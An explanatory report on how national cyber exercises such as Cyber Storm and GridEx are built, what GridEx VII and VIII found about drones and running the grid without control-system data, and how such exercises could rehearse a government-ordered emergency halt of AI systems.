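# National cyber exercises and how they could rehearse an emergency halt of AI systems

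## How a national cyber exercise is built and run

A national cyber exercise is a planned rehearsal in which government agencies and the companies behind essential services respond to an invented attack on computer systems. The players receive simulated alarms, phone calls and news reports and react as they would in a real attack, while observers take notes. The organisers hope to find weaknesses in everyone's emergency plans while mistakes are still harmless. These might include an out-of-date contact list, or two agencies that each expect the other to lead. Another purpose is to introduce people who would have to work together in a crisis. Many players in Cyber Storm, the US government's exercise, meet these people for the first time there, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*.

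A government might one day order an emergency AI halt, a deliberate, rapid stop to some or all AI systems, because it judges that letting them run is too dangerous. Such an order could reach cloud companies, banks, hospitals and grid operators within hours. Somebody would have to tell them what to switch off, hear from them what had stopped working, and decide when to switch it back on. Cyber exercises already bring many of these organisations into one invented crisis, with a script and a staff to run it, so they are a sensible place to look for evidence on how a halt might go. Judging by their public descriptions, they do not rehearse one at present. The announcement of the tenth Cyber Storm, carried by HSToday, mentions AI risks as one of several threats to infrastructure, alongside geopolitical activity and compromised network equipment.

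### Objectives, scenario and script

American organisers share a method, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains and publishes as *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs Cyber Storm, says on its exercises page that it applies the method to everything from two-hour seminars to exercises lasting several days. The ninth Cyber Storm, held in April 2024, can illustrate the steps.

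Planners begin by setting objectives. FEMA wants each objective to be specific and measurable and to have a deadline. In its model example, staff in the fictional town of Central City must send out a public alert about a hazardous material spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. Cyber Storm IX had four broader objectives, none with a time limit or pass mark. According to CISA's account of the exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), they included clarifying who is responsible for what in a significant cyber event and assessing how well participants share information. An exercise with objectives like these can reveal many problems, but it is hard to say afterwards whether anyone failed it. Participating organisations can add narrower training objectives of their own.

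Planners write the scenario after setting the objectives, and choose events that will test them. The scenario has to be plausible, but it isn't meant as a forecast. In Cyber Storm IX, a fictional group of attackers broke in through badly configured cloud services, and the food and agriculture sector took most of the damage. The planners also fix the "ground truth", the details of the scenario that must stay the same throughout, so that players who ask the exercise staff the same question get the same answer.

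This planning takes up to five formal meetings, and most of the drafting happens between them. FEMA advises against major changes at or after the last meeting. The planners know the scenario in advance, so they do not normally take part as players.

Their main product is the master scenario event list, a script that gives the time, recipient and expected action for every inject. An inject is a piece of scenario information, such as a simulated alarm, call or news report, that exercise staff give players to prompt a response. The entry below is invented, but it has the fields that FEMA recommends in the HSEEP manual.

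| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 47 |
| Scenario time | Day 1, 10:20 |
| Type and mode | Inject, by telephone |
| From | Exercise staff, playing the utility's cloud provider |
| To | Duty manager, IT service desk, at a regional electricity utility |
| Message | "We have lost the servers that host your outage-reporting site. We can't yet say why, or when they will be back." |
| Expected response | Open an incident, move outage reports to the backup phone line, and notify the electricity sector's information-sharing centre by 10:50 |
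| Objective | Report a serious incident outside the company within 30 minutes |
| Notes | If nobody has notified the centre by 11:00, release event 48: a reporter asks the press office about the failure |

Event 48 in this example is a contingency inject, a second prompt that staff send only if the players miss something important. If players act earlier than scripted, controllers record the time and let play continue. The most important line is the expected response, which planners can fill in only if the utility already has a procedure for such a failure. Without one, they can observe what people do but have nothing to measure it against.

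### Players, local planners and exercise control

Organisers recruit players from well beyond the IT department. Cyber Storm IX included shop-floor and customer-care staff, lawyers, press officers and senior leaders. To find suitable companies, organisers rely on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which are membership bodies, usually one per sector, whose members warn each other about threats. The Department of Homeland Security worked with ISACs to identify private-sector participants for Cyber Storm III in 2010, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*. An ISAC can also represent members who do not play in full. Eight states were full players in Cyber Storm V in 2016, while others took part through the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments.

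The electricity sector's centre, the E-ISAC, also hosts its own exercise, GridEx. The E-ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. According to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII* (2026), speakers from several ISACs have argued that cooperation between the centres is increasingly essential in a crisis. ISAC staff have an interest in making that argument, but an AI halt would involve several sectors from the first hour, and the centres are among the few existing channels between a government and thousands of separate companies.

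In a participating organisation, a local planner adapts the shared scenario to the site. Jesse Sythe, a guest on the security consultancy Gate 15's podcast (2026), coordinated five editions of GridEx, starting in 2013, at a Connecticut control centre of the utility Eversource. The job included managing the injects and the event list, building scenarios for the control-room simulator and listing things to fix afterwards. Sythe now manages the whole GridEx programme. Local planning lets a utility rehearse with its own equipment and weak points in mind, but it also means that no two organisations take quite the same test, so their results are hard to combine.

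Exercise control is the staff who release injects, play absent parties and can pause or stop the exercise. About one hundred planners from government and industry did this for Cyber Storm IX at CISA headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. Some controllers work in a simulation cell, where they play every organisation that the scenario needs but that isn't taking part. If a cloud provider is absent, the controllers have to guess its answers, so a smooth exchange in the exercise is weak evidence of how the real provider would respond.

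During play, the players stay at their normal desks, receive the injects that describe the trouble at their organisation, and respond according to policy and procedure. In 2024 play lasted three days, with simulated news and social media showing how the public saw events. Nobody attacks a live network, as CISA told prospective players in its recruitment sheet. Real emergencies take precedence, and FEMA tells organisers to plan for pausing, postponing or cancelling the exercise if one interferes.

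### Three formats

Cyber Storm's arrangement is one of three that recur among large exercises.

- A **tabletop exercise** is a facilitated discussion in which players say what they would do, without operating real systems.
- In a **distributed exercise** the players stay at their workplaces and act out their response to injects that arrive there. GridEx uses the name "distributed play" for the part in which each organisation runs its own version of a shared scenario from its normal workplace.
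- In a **live-fire exercise** teams defend working computer systems, built for the purpose, against real attacks by an opposing team.

Organisers often combine formats, depending on what they want to observe. GridEx VIII, in November 2025, had two days of distributed play followed by a tabletop on the third day, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). In a tabletop, executives can work out who has the authority to cut off a region's power, which technical skill cannot settle, but they cannot test whether the duty engineer's phone number still works. Exercises with opposing teams need a good deal of support. Cyber Shield 2026, a National Guard exercise in which an opposing force imitated attackers while other teams protected the networks of a simulated power system, took more than a year of planning and the support of 300 personnel.

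### From the hotwash to corrective actions

As soon as play ends, a facilitator leads the players in a "hotwash", a discussion of what went well and what did not. Controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. The evaluators then reconstruct who did what and when, compare it with what the plans required, and look for the cause of each gap. If someone called an ISAC late, for example, the cause might be a tired manager or a plan that didn't assign the call to anyone.

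Their conclusions go into the after-action report, the organiser's written account of what an exercise found and what should be corrected. Under the HSEEP method, senior leaders of the participating organisations review the draft and confirm its observations before a further meeting to seek consensus on the final text. CISA likewise promised players in Cyber Storm IX that the participants would develop the findings together. Organisations are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but the report is probably less likely to single out anyone who did badly. The published report is therefore fairly good evidence of the problems it describes, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

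Each weakness should lead to a corrective action with an owner and a deadline, and someone should track the action until it is complete. Carrying it out is up to the organisation concerned, and the FEMA method includes no way to enforce it. Some lessons also inform the design of the next exercise. NERC's report on GridEx VIII, released on 2 March 2026, a little over three months after the exercise, included improvements planned for GridEx IX in 2027, as APPA noted.

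Who may see these documents depends on their label under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a convention that security teams around the world use for sharing sensitive information. TLP:RED material is for the named recipients only. Recipients may share TLP:AMBER material with colleagues and clients who need to know, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT material only with colleagues who need to know. They may share TLP:GREEN material with professional peers but not on public channels, and TLP:CLEAR material with anyone. The protocol is not a legal classification, so it works only if people respect it. CISA's report on Cyber Storm IX carries the CLEAR label on every page.

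### An outage that the authorities choose

Nearly all of this setup would also work for rehearsing an emergency AI halt. The difference, which matters throughout, is that the authorities choose the outage in a halt, whereas an adversary causes it in a cyberattack.

The first hour after losing a service may feel much the same to a hospital whether the cause is an attack or something else. After a run of technology failures, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, argued in November 2026 that operators need to withstand outages whether or not an attacker is behind them (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). He also said that no cyberattack was tied to a recent ground stop by the Federal Aviation Administration. A ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off, is itself a small example of a chosen outage.

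A halt resembles an attack less once people start to respond. After an attack, everyone except the attacker wants the service back, and a team that restores it early has done well, whereas restoring it early during a halt would break the order. The authorities could also warn people before a halt, exempt some users or call it off, and they would have to answer for the damage. None of this applies when an enemy causes the damage. An existing exercise can therefore show whether messages get through and whether operators cope without a system they rely on, but it can show much less about whether they would obey an order to keep doing without it.

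The table lists the three long-running series. Other rehearsals relevant to a halt fit its columns less well because the financial sector has several separate series, Russia's tests involve its working networks, and many organisers run AI-crisis tabletops.

| Exercise | Organiser | First held | Frequency | Recent edition | Format | Scale of that edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx | NERC, through the E-ISAC | 2011 | Every two years | GridEx VIII, November 2025 | Distributed play, then a tabletop | More than 370 organisations |
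| Cyber Storm | CISA | 2006 | About every two years | Cyber Storm IX, April 2024; the tenth was scheduled for autumn 2026 | Distributed | More than 2,200 participants |
| Locked Shields | NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, Estonia | 2010 | Every year | Locked Shields 2025 | Live-fire | About 4,000 participants from 41 countries |

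## GridEx, the North American power-grid exercise

NERC held the first GridEx in November 2011 and has repeated it every other November since. Players have to keep the grid running through a simulated attack by a hostile state, according to the *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* from the training company SANS. The attack is both physical and digital, so a utility may have to handle malware in its offices and damage to a substation on the same morning.

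NERC hosts GridEx, but it also writes the grid's reliability standards and helps enforce them with fines, so a utility might reasonably hesitate to reveal its weak points. The E-ISAC therefore does not share what its members tell it with NERC's enforcement staff.

### Distributed play and the executive tabletop

Distributed play takes up the first two days. If the E-ISAC's common script calls for an attack on a substation, a utility's local planner might pick a real substation, work out which customers would lose power and write the alarms that the control room would see. During play, exercise staff near Washington run the shared part of the scenario.

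Local planners cannot change the scenario freely, because neighbouring utilities share power lines. If one utility plays a line as destroyed while its neighbour plays it as working, whoever coordinates the two will be responding to contradictory information. Rehearsing an AI halt would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a bank, a hospital and a utility may all use the same cloud provider and would need to agree on whether it was running.

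On the third day, invited utility executives and senior government officials hold an executive tabletop to discuss decisions that a control room cannot make by itself. In GridEx VII, in 2023, these included how to run the grid after losing telemetry, the measurements that field equipment automatically sends to a control centre.

The executives also have a say in what NERC recommends afterwards. Those who played in GridEx VII met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations in the E-ISAC's report, according to Daily Energy Insider. Their agreement makes the recommendations more credible as a plan, because many of the people who would have to carry them out have already accepted them. Seeking it probably also keeps out proposals that either the industry or the government strongly dislikes.

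### Participation since 2017

GridEx had more participating organisations in 2017 and 2019 than it has had since.

| Edition | Date | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx IV | November 2017 | About 450 |
| GridEx V | November 2019 | 526 |
| GridEx VI | November 2021 | 293 |
| GridEx VII | November 2023 | 252 |
| GridEx VIII | November 2025 | More than 370 |

Participation fell most at GridEx VI, when the E-ISAC introduced a rule tying it to membership. The pandemic may also have kept some organisations away. Neither explains very well why participation fell again in 2023, when the rule was no longer new and most pandemic restrictions had ended.

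The recovery in 2025 is easier to explain. SecurityWeek (2025) attributed it partly to new ways of taking part, and the E-ISAC reported a 70 percent rise in participation by small and medium-sized utilities. Daniel Graham, the chief security and compliance officer at Basin Electric Power Cooperative, described the new options in an article for the Midwest Reliability Organization, a regional body under NERC. One is "GridEx-in-a-Box", a smaller exercise for utilities with few staff. It has two short scenarios, one on physical security and one on cybersecurity, each with an abbreviated event list. The planner picks the injects that suit the utility's systems. The E-ISAC also offers a ready-made tabletop exercise with a slide deck and facilitator notes.

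Graham wrote that participation "continued to grow" in 2025, but it had shrunk in both previous editions. The totals are also a crude measure of how much rehearsal took place, because a cooperative with a handful of players and a utility that runs the full exercise at several sites each count as one organisation. Having more small utilities in the exercise still helps anyone planning for an outage across the whole sector, because a government would need to reach them too.

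Utilities also have a regulatory reason to take part. NERC's security standard CIP-008 requires utilities to test their cyber incident response plans at least once every 15 calendar months, and CIP-003 has a similar requirement with a 36-month interval. GridEx can count as a test, but it takes place only every 24 months, so a utility under the 15-month rule needs another test in between. Graham suggests using the small-utility materials for this. An AI halt scenario would presumably count as a test only if it also exercised the utility's cyber incident plan. A halt ordered for reasons unrelated to a cyberattack might not, so planners who wanted utilities to choose the scenario would have to design it with the standards in mind.

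### The scenario and recommendations of GridEx VIII

GridEx VIII ran from 18 to 20 November 2025. Its scenario subjected a fictional country to cyber, drone and ballistic attacks while it hosted a large sporting event during a heat wave. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also lists military threats in the scenario. The setting made the attacks harder to handle, because hot weather raises electricity demand, leaving less spare generation to replace a damaged plant, and a sporting event keeps police and officials busy elsewhere. The scenario was also topical, since the United States, Canada and Mexico were due to host the football World Cup the following summer.

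In the tabletop exercise, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. A switchyard connects a plant to the grid, so damaging it can cut off the plant's output without touching the reactor. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, the attacks led to extensive load shedding, in which operators cut off some customers to keep demand from exceeding supply and causing a much larger blackout.

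Load shedding, in which operators deliberately cut power to some customers so that others can keep it, is the closest thing in GridEx to an emergency AI halt. But grid operators are authorized in advance to shed load without first asking an executive or a minister, and utilities have plans for which circuits to cut first. Cloud companies have no comparable arrangement for which AI systems to stop first or who may give the order. How easily a control room sheds load in an exercise is therefore a poor guide to how smoothly a first AI halt would go.

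NERC's lessons-learned report of March 2026 contains recommendations from both distributed play and the tabletop. One is that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council improve their communication processes so that they can keep coordinating in a large-scale emergency, as ThreatBeat reported. Reliability coordinators monitor the grid across whole regions and can direct the companies that operate it. The council is a group of utility executives that represents the industry to the federal government.

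The recommendation is sensible because, if the two groups lose touch, the executives may advise a cabinet secretary using information about the grid that is two hours old. A government that had halted AI systems would face the same risk, since the engineers who could see what had stopped working would probably not be the people talking to ministers.

The other main recommendations concerned drones. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to:

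- work with the industry to identify technology that utilities can lawfully use against drones;
- consolidate the guidance that different agencies have issued, and make clear which methods of detection are legal;
- explain what help utilities can expect from government during an attack.

NERC also wanted clear guidance on restricting drone flights over critical infrastructure. The trade press gave all this a good deal of attention, partly because the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February and the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly urged energy companies to tighten security.

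### Drones that utilities may not stop

If a utility's sensors detect several drones approaching a substation, its staff can track them and call the police. They can also compare the drones with the usual traffic around the site, as utilities already do. But they cannot count on being allowed to jam the drones or bring them down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a drone like any other aircraft and grants very few exceptions to the rules against interfering with one, NERC spokeswoman Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive. Utilities are reluctant to act because of these restrictions and the penalties for breaking them. In practice they deal with a drone only once it is on the ground, "which is often too late", Mielcarek said.

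The law on detection is not entirely clear either. Some detectors intercept the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which can conflict with wiretapping law. The Department of Homeland Security has published guidance on detection technology for critical infrastructure, but players in GridEx VIII still wanted to know which laws applied and what they could legally install.

At the time of the exercise, utilities could not count on the authorities to stop a drone. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring one down in the United States, according to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These agencies were badly overstretched. Stadiums and other venues had asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Homeland Security for help with drones 121,000 times since 2018 and had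 received it 77 times, about once in every 1,600 requests. Those figures do not cover utilities, but a utility would have been asking the same agencies.

A month after the exercise, the SAFER SKIES Act allowed trained state and local officers to take down drones for the first time, but they could not use this power until the training standards and list of approved equipment took effect on 1 July 2026. Charlie O'Connell of Fortem Technologies, an airspace security firm, told Utility Dive that the change should make it more practical for utilities and local authorities to work together. Fortem stands to gain from more spending on drone defence, but the claim is plausible. Utilities still have to wait for trained officers, however, and many substations are a long drive from the nearest one. The act also does not help utilities in Canada, which took part in the exercise too.

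A utility can limit the damage from drones by installing better sensors, keeping spare transformers and avoiding dependence on any one site, but permission to stop a drone in flight has to come from a legislature or a regulator. NERC asked governments to clarify what is already lawful and, in Mielcarek's words, "to decide the safest and best way" of stopping drones over utility sites. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, goes further and is seeking changes that would let companies themselves intercept drones over their facilities. NERC's caution is understandable, since a falling drone or a jammed signal can endanger bystanders.

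GridEx was useful because it brought executives who lacked the authority to act against drones together with officials from the governments that could grant it, and gave them a specific attack to discuss. The exercise did not discover the problem, since the aviation rules were public and anyone at a utility could have learned about them by asking a lawyer. The load shedding in the scenario is not evidence of how much damage real drones would do, because the planners wrote the attack. Most drone incidents near critical infrastructure so far appear to have been surveillance, according to Melissa Swisher of the airspace intelligence company SkySafe.

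An AI halt could run into the same kind of gap. A utility that suspects an AI tool of giving its operators dangerous advice can stop using it, but cannot make the supplier switch it off for everyone else and may not know which official can. American law on the grid itself is clearer. Once the president has declared a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order emergency measures for up to 15 days and can renew the order. But such an order must be meant to protect or restore the grid, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping AI systems that threatened something else. A tabletop exercise with the relevant lawyers present could establish fairly cheaply, before a real halt, which powers would apply.

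### Earlier recommendations and what came of them

From GridEx IV to GridEx VIII, recurring recommendations have been for communications that still work in a severe emergency and for coordination between the industry and government. The GridEx VII tabletop produced proposals on both, and another on how energy markets should operate during a long disruption. Two years later, NERC again recommended better communication, this time between the reliability coordinators and the industry's council of executives.

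GridEx reports may keep describing communication problems because nobody acts on them. The scenarios could also explain the repetition, since planners aim to make each one hard enough to cause trouble, and when they succeed, communication between many organisations is one of the first things to suffer. A utility could have fixed everything that went wrong in 2023 and still have struggled in 2025. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to see the same test repeated, or a public list of recommendations with the status of each.

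NERC's statements on progress are encouraging but general. In 2022, its representatives and federal officials said that GridEx VI had helped the industry prepare for the security threats it then faced, according to RTO Insider's *NERC*. After GridEx VII, the E-ISAC's chief executive, Manny Cancel, said that lessons learned were no use "if we don't put them into practice". The E-ISAC was drawing up an action plan, and several companies had already begun carrying out some of the recommendations. Jesse Sythe's job as manager of the GridEx programme includes following up on them. All these assurances come from people with a stake in the exercise, and companies that have begun carrying out a recommendation may be far from finishing.

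The clearest change is in the exercise itself. The E-ISAC introduced its options for small utilities, and participation rose. The organisers could make that change on their own, but most of the recommendations depend on hundreds of companies or on two national governments.

Planning has begun for the next edition, GridEx IX, which is due in 2027. Registration was open by October 2026, when Gate 15 interviewed Sythe. Anyone who wanted the exercise to include an AI halt would have to approach the planners well before their final planning meeting.

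## Running the power grid without control-system data

At the GridEx VII tabletop on 16 November 2023, executives discussed how to run a power grid that its operators could no longer monitor properly. Losing the ability to monitor the grid does not by itself cause a blackout, because automatic equipment in substations and power stations keeps responding to faults and changes in demand. But control-room staff no longer know which lines are close to overloading, and they can't fix problems remotely. The longer this lasts, the more likely an ordinary fault is to grow into a large one.

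### How operators see the grid

Sensors in a substation measure voltage and current and detect whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. A small on-site computer, the remote terminal unit, sends these readings to the utility's control centre. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software there collects the readings and updates the operators' screens every few seconds. It also sends commands back to the substation, so an operator can open a breaker 200 kilometres away with a mouse click.

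A utility's SCADA covers its own equipment. Control centres exchange live data through the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP) to learn what is happening on their neighbours' lines. Reliability coordinators need these links most because they rely on utilities for much of their data.

A program called the state estimator calculates the voltages across the network that best fit all the readings and a model of how the lines connect. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation on one line and 70 flow out on a second, and the meter on the third and last line has failed. The estimator can work out that about 30 megawatts are leaving on the third line. It can also flag a meter whose readings don't fit with the others. Contingency analysis uses the estimate to calculate what would happen if a particular line or power station failed next. Automatic generation control adjusts the output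 of power stations to keep supply and demand in balance. Together with SCADA, these programs make up the energy management system (EMS).

| What fails | What operators lose first | What they still have |
|---|---|---|
| One remote terminal unit | Readings and remote control at one substation | An estimate for that site, if there are enough readings nearby |
| SCADA | Readings and remote control across the utility, and with them the state estimate | Telephones, and the automatic equipment on site |
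| ICCP | Neighbours' data | The utility's own SCADA |
| State estimator | Warning of what the next failure would do | Raw readings and remote control |

Failures like these are common and mostly short. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 failures over three years. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none cut off power to customers. The count excludes failures shorter than 30 minutes, so the typical failure is even shorter. Causes included failed firewalls, a lightning strike and a drained backup battery.

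This is good evidence that one utility can cope for an hour while its neighbours watch over the area. It is little evidence that utilities could cope with an outage across several regions, or even a long one at a single utility. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a break that interrupted SCADA communications for eleven and a half hours.

Wrong data can be more dangerous than missing data because people and machines act on it. In another case in the guide, an error in a routine model update, rather than an attack, led automatic generation control to send invalid instructions to power stations. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a failed link, also not caused by an attack, that left two communications servers each acting as the primary one, with databases that no longer matched. PJM runs the grid and the electricity market in all or part of 13 eastern states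 and Washington, DC.

### The GridEx VII tabletop, act by act

The scenario opened with compromised ICCP software. An attacker who controls that software might block the data or quietly alter it, so a control centre that learns of the compromise has to consider cutting links that still seem to work, which would mean causing a data outage itself.

How much this matters depends on the state of the grid. A staff study by the federal energy regulator, FERC (2017), of how eight organisations would restart a blacked-out grid concluded that ICCP was not critical because transmission operators work from their own SCADA. In GridEx VII, however, the ICCP links failed while the grid was still running, when a reliability coordinator needs data from both sides of a boundary to notice that trouble at one utility is about to overload a line at another.

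Next, the voice and data backbones failed. These are the long-distance networks that carry calls and measurements. Without ICCP, a control centre can still ring its neighbours for their readings, but a failed voice network makes that much harder. The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of transmission companies, had already asked utilities which capabilities they would most need without SCADA and the EMS. According to NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), they ranked voice contact with outside organisations first out of 11, voice contact with their own staff second, and state estimation eighth.

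Attacks on substations followed. Operators would normally see within seconds which breakers had opened. Without telemetry, they can't easily tell a destroyed substation from one that has lost its data link, so someone has to go and look. The damage also changes the network, so the control room's last good diagram becomes less reliable when the staff need it most.

Then a market operator received a ransom demand. In much of North America, power stations offer electricity to a market operator, whose software calculates every few minutes which of them should run and at what price. If the operator can no longer trust that software, it can still tell power stations to run, but it may not know what to pay them.

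The last stage of the tabletop exercise covered the situation one month later. By then, payment problems would also threaten reliability, since a power station that hadn't been paid reliably for weeks would still have to buy fuel. Staff would also be worn out. NATF had warned that utilities could not keep up manual operation indefinitely, partly because the same people would also be repairing the system.

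### What the executives recommended

The recommendations covered alternative data links, running the grid on minimal data and manual methods, and long suspensions of electricity markets. None of them was a finished plan. For example, Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* describes the communications proposal as "potentially deploying" options to keep voice and data going.

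An alternative data link helps only if it doesn't fail along with the first. NERC warned in its study of EMS failures that two telecommunications suppliers may route their traffic through the same hub, even when their cables take different paths, so a utility with two links may still have a single point of failure. NERC advised testing for this by simulating the failure. Some of the organisations in the FERC study could send a few key readings over a cellular network if the usual link went down, which is cheaper than duplicating everything.

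Australia has suspended electricity markets twice in the past decade. After a statewide blackout in September 2016, the market in South Australia stayed suspended for 13 days. In June 2022 the national market operator suspended trading across the whole of its eastern grid for about nine days and told power stations directly when to run. The power stayed on in 2022, but the operator still had its control systems and telephones, and existing rules covered how to set prices and compensate generators during a suspension. The GridEx VII scenario removed much of that control and communications capability. A suspension lasting a month or more would also test the pricing and compensation rules, because rules written for a few days may not give a small generator enough cash to keep buying gas.

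After GridEx VII, NERC's *RSTC Agenda June 11 2024* (2024) listed for approval a guideline on operating generating units during a complete loss of communications. Work on the guideline may well have started before the exercise, so not much of it can be credited to GridEx VII.

### Why a short list of readings matters

The main reason to plan with minimal data is the time it takes to collect readings by telephone. Suppose a control centre normally monitors 500 readings and has to collect them this way, with five people making calls that take two minutes each.

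- All 500 readings take 1,000 minutes of calls, or **200 minutes** with five people.
- The 40 most critical readings take 80 minutes of calls, or **16 minutes** with five people.

By the end of the longer round, the first reading is more than three hours old, and the grid may have changed a good deal since. Hiring more callers is a poor solution, because collecting all 500 readings in 16 minutes would take 63 callers, and each call would also need someone at the right meter to answer it.

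Batteries also limit the time available. In the FERC study, substations typically had at least eight hours of backup power, enough for the five callers to complete two full rounds of the long list or thirty of the short one. A utility should have its engineers choose the 40 readings before the emergency. Some of the organisations in the study had already decided which substations they would send people to first, such as those beside large power stations and those that connect to neighbouring utilities.

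FERC describes how staff would run the grid without control-system data. Field staff would read the meters aloud over a radio or telephone, and support staff would enter the numbers in a spreadsheet. Substation meters usually show amperes while control centres work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables. People known as "pinners" would mark up a paper diagram of the network, or stick coloured pins in it, to show which lines are live. Field staff would work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours if necessary, in buildings that may have a cot or two but often have no toilet. One organisation pointed out that a power cut could leave fuel for backup generators stuck in a delivery truck behind an electric garage door.

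Power station staff can monitor and control frequency with the plant's own equipment. A restart therefore begins with small "islands", each made up of a power station and some nearby customers. Manual methods work best at this stage. Operators need the state estimator more as they join the islands, because more things can go wrong. They may prefer to leave the islands apart for a while, particularly if the cause of a cyberattack is still unknown and might bring down the larger grid again.

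All eight organisations said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA, though more slowly. That is encouraging, but they had volunteered, and FERC had chosen them partly for their experience. Most had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises, so they were largely describing plans they had not practised.

A more recent drill shows how hard it is to close that gap. On 13 and 14 May 2026, PJM and its members practised restarting the grid after a simulated blackout of PJM's entire region, with 255 participants on the first day and 244 on the second (Thomas, 2026, *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary*). PJM's dispatchers used a training simulator, which normally reproduces the screens that dispatchers would lose if SCADA failed. The organisers had also checked everyone's telephone numbers the day before, a sensible way to avoid wasting participants'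 time, but this meant the drill could not reveal an out-of-date number. The drill did show that some restoration plans needed minor updates.

### Ukraine and Plum Island

The best-known real case is the attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015, which FERC gave as a reason for its study. Attackers took over the control systems of three distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled devices connecting the substations to the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies worked without full remote control for months.

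Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that crews can end a blackout by operating the grid manually, and that manual operation can continue in some form for a long time. But the crews had an easier task than the one in GridEx VII. The high-voltage grid that fed the three companies was still live, so the crews were reconnecting customers to a working supply. They also had substations that could be operated by hand and staff who knew how to do it. A heavily automated utility might have fewer such substations and fewer staff with those skills.

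The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) rehearsed a harder case in November 2018 on Plum Island, off Long Island. Utility staff and researchers tried to restart a small isolated grid that, in the scenario, had been without power for weeks. They began with a black start, in which a generator that needs no outside electricity energises a line to the next power station. An opposing team attacked the equipment as they worked. DARPA was testing tools to show operators which readings they could trust and to provide an emergency network separate from the compromised one.

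The Plum Island trials reproduced the practical difficulties better than the GridEx tabletop did, because crews had to get real equipment running while someone interfered with it. But the grid was tiny and specialists were on hand to help, whereas a real emergency across several states would spread them very thinly. The trials also gave no evidence about markets or executives' decisions, which were the tabletop's main subjects.

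### CI Fortify and isolation for weeks

On 5 May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify to prepare critical infrastructure operators to disconnect from other networks and keep working, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026). Operators should plan for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. They should also practise replacing systems or switching to manual work in case isolation fails. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure* says the initiative assumes that in a conflict, suppliers, telecommunications and cloud platforms will be unreliable and attackers will already be inside operators' networks.

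Isolation on these terms is milder than what happened in the GridEx VII scenario. A utility that disconnects its control network from the outside should keep its own SCADA, provided that the system doesn't depend on external connections. This makes "weeks to months" more realistic than it would be for a utility relying entirely on telephones and paper. But isolation can still affect others. In more detailed guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), that country's cyber agency, warns that it can interrupt connections with other utilities and with the organisations that dispatch power. A utility that protected itself might therefore leave its reliability coordinator unable to see its part of the grid. If many utilities did so at the same time, they would recreate part of the GridEx VII scenario even without an attack.

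The guidance, which WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* lists as a joint publication with CISA, includes a staged plan for a fictional transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on the company's own premises from reaching them remotely.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and the rest of the company.
4. Cut the less important links between control systems.
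5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. The outage is deliberate, as it would be in an emergency AI halt. However, the company makes this decision about its own network and can reverse it at any time, whereas in a halt it would be obeying someone else's decision.

The plan also needs a full test, because a control system may rely on the office network to check passwords or set its clocks without anyone noticing until the connection is gone. The Australian guidance recommends periodically isolating all the vital systems, since a partial test can miss such dependencies. It is hard to say how many utilities could pass a full test. According to TechTarget, CISA has promised targeted assessments of what stands in the way of isolation and recovery, and the results would be better evidence than plans.

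### What the grid would lose in an AI halt

Utilities and grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. They also use it to search aerial photographs for trees growing too close to power lines and to predict which equipment will fail. Staff use language models for office work and writing software. SCADA and ICCP do not need AI to move data, and state estimation and automatic generation control have traditionally relied on physical models and conventional control methods. In most control rooms, then, a sudden loss of AI would look very little like the GridEx VII scenario, because the screens would stay on and operators could still control breakers remotely.

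Operators would probably notice the loss of forecasts first. Load and wind forecasting ranked last among NATF's 11 capabilities, which suggests that a grid can manage without good forecasts for a while. But that ranking was for an emergency in which much else had already failed, and it dates from 2017, when wind and solar supplied less of the electricity. A poor forecast can leave the grid short of power hours later, when the sun goes down and too few power stations are ready to replace the solar farms. Operators could return to older statistical methods if they had maintained them. They would also need to know whether the halt order covered a small forecasting model running on their own computers.

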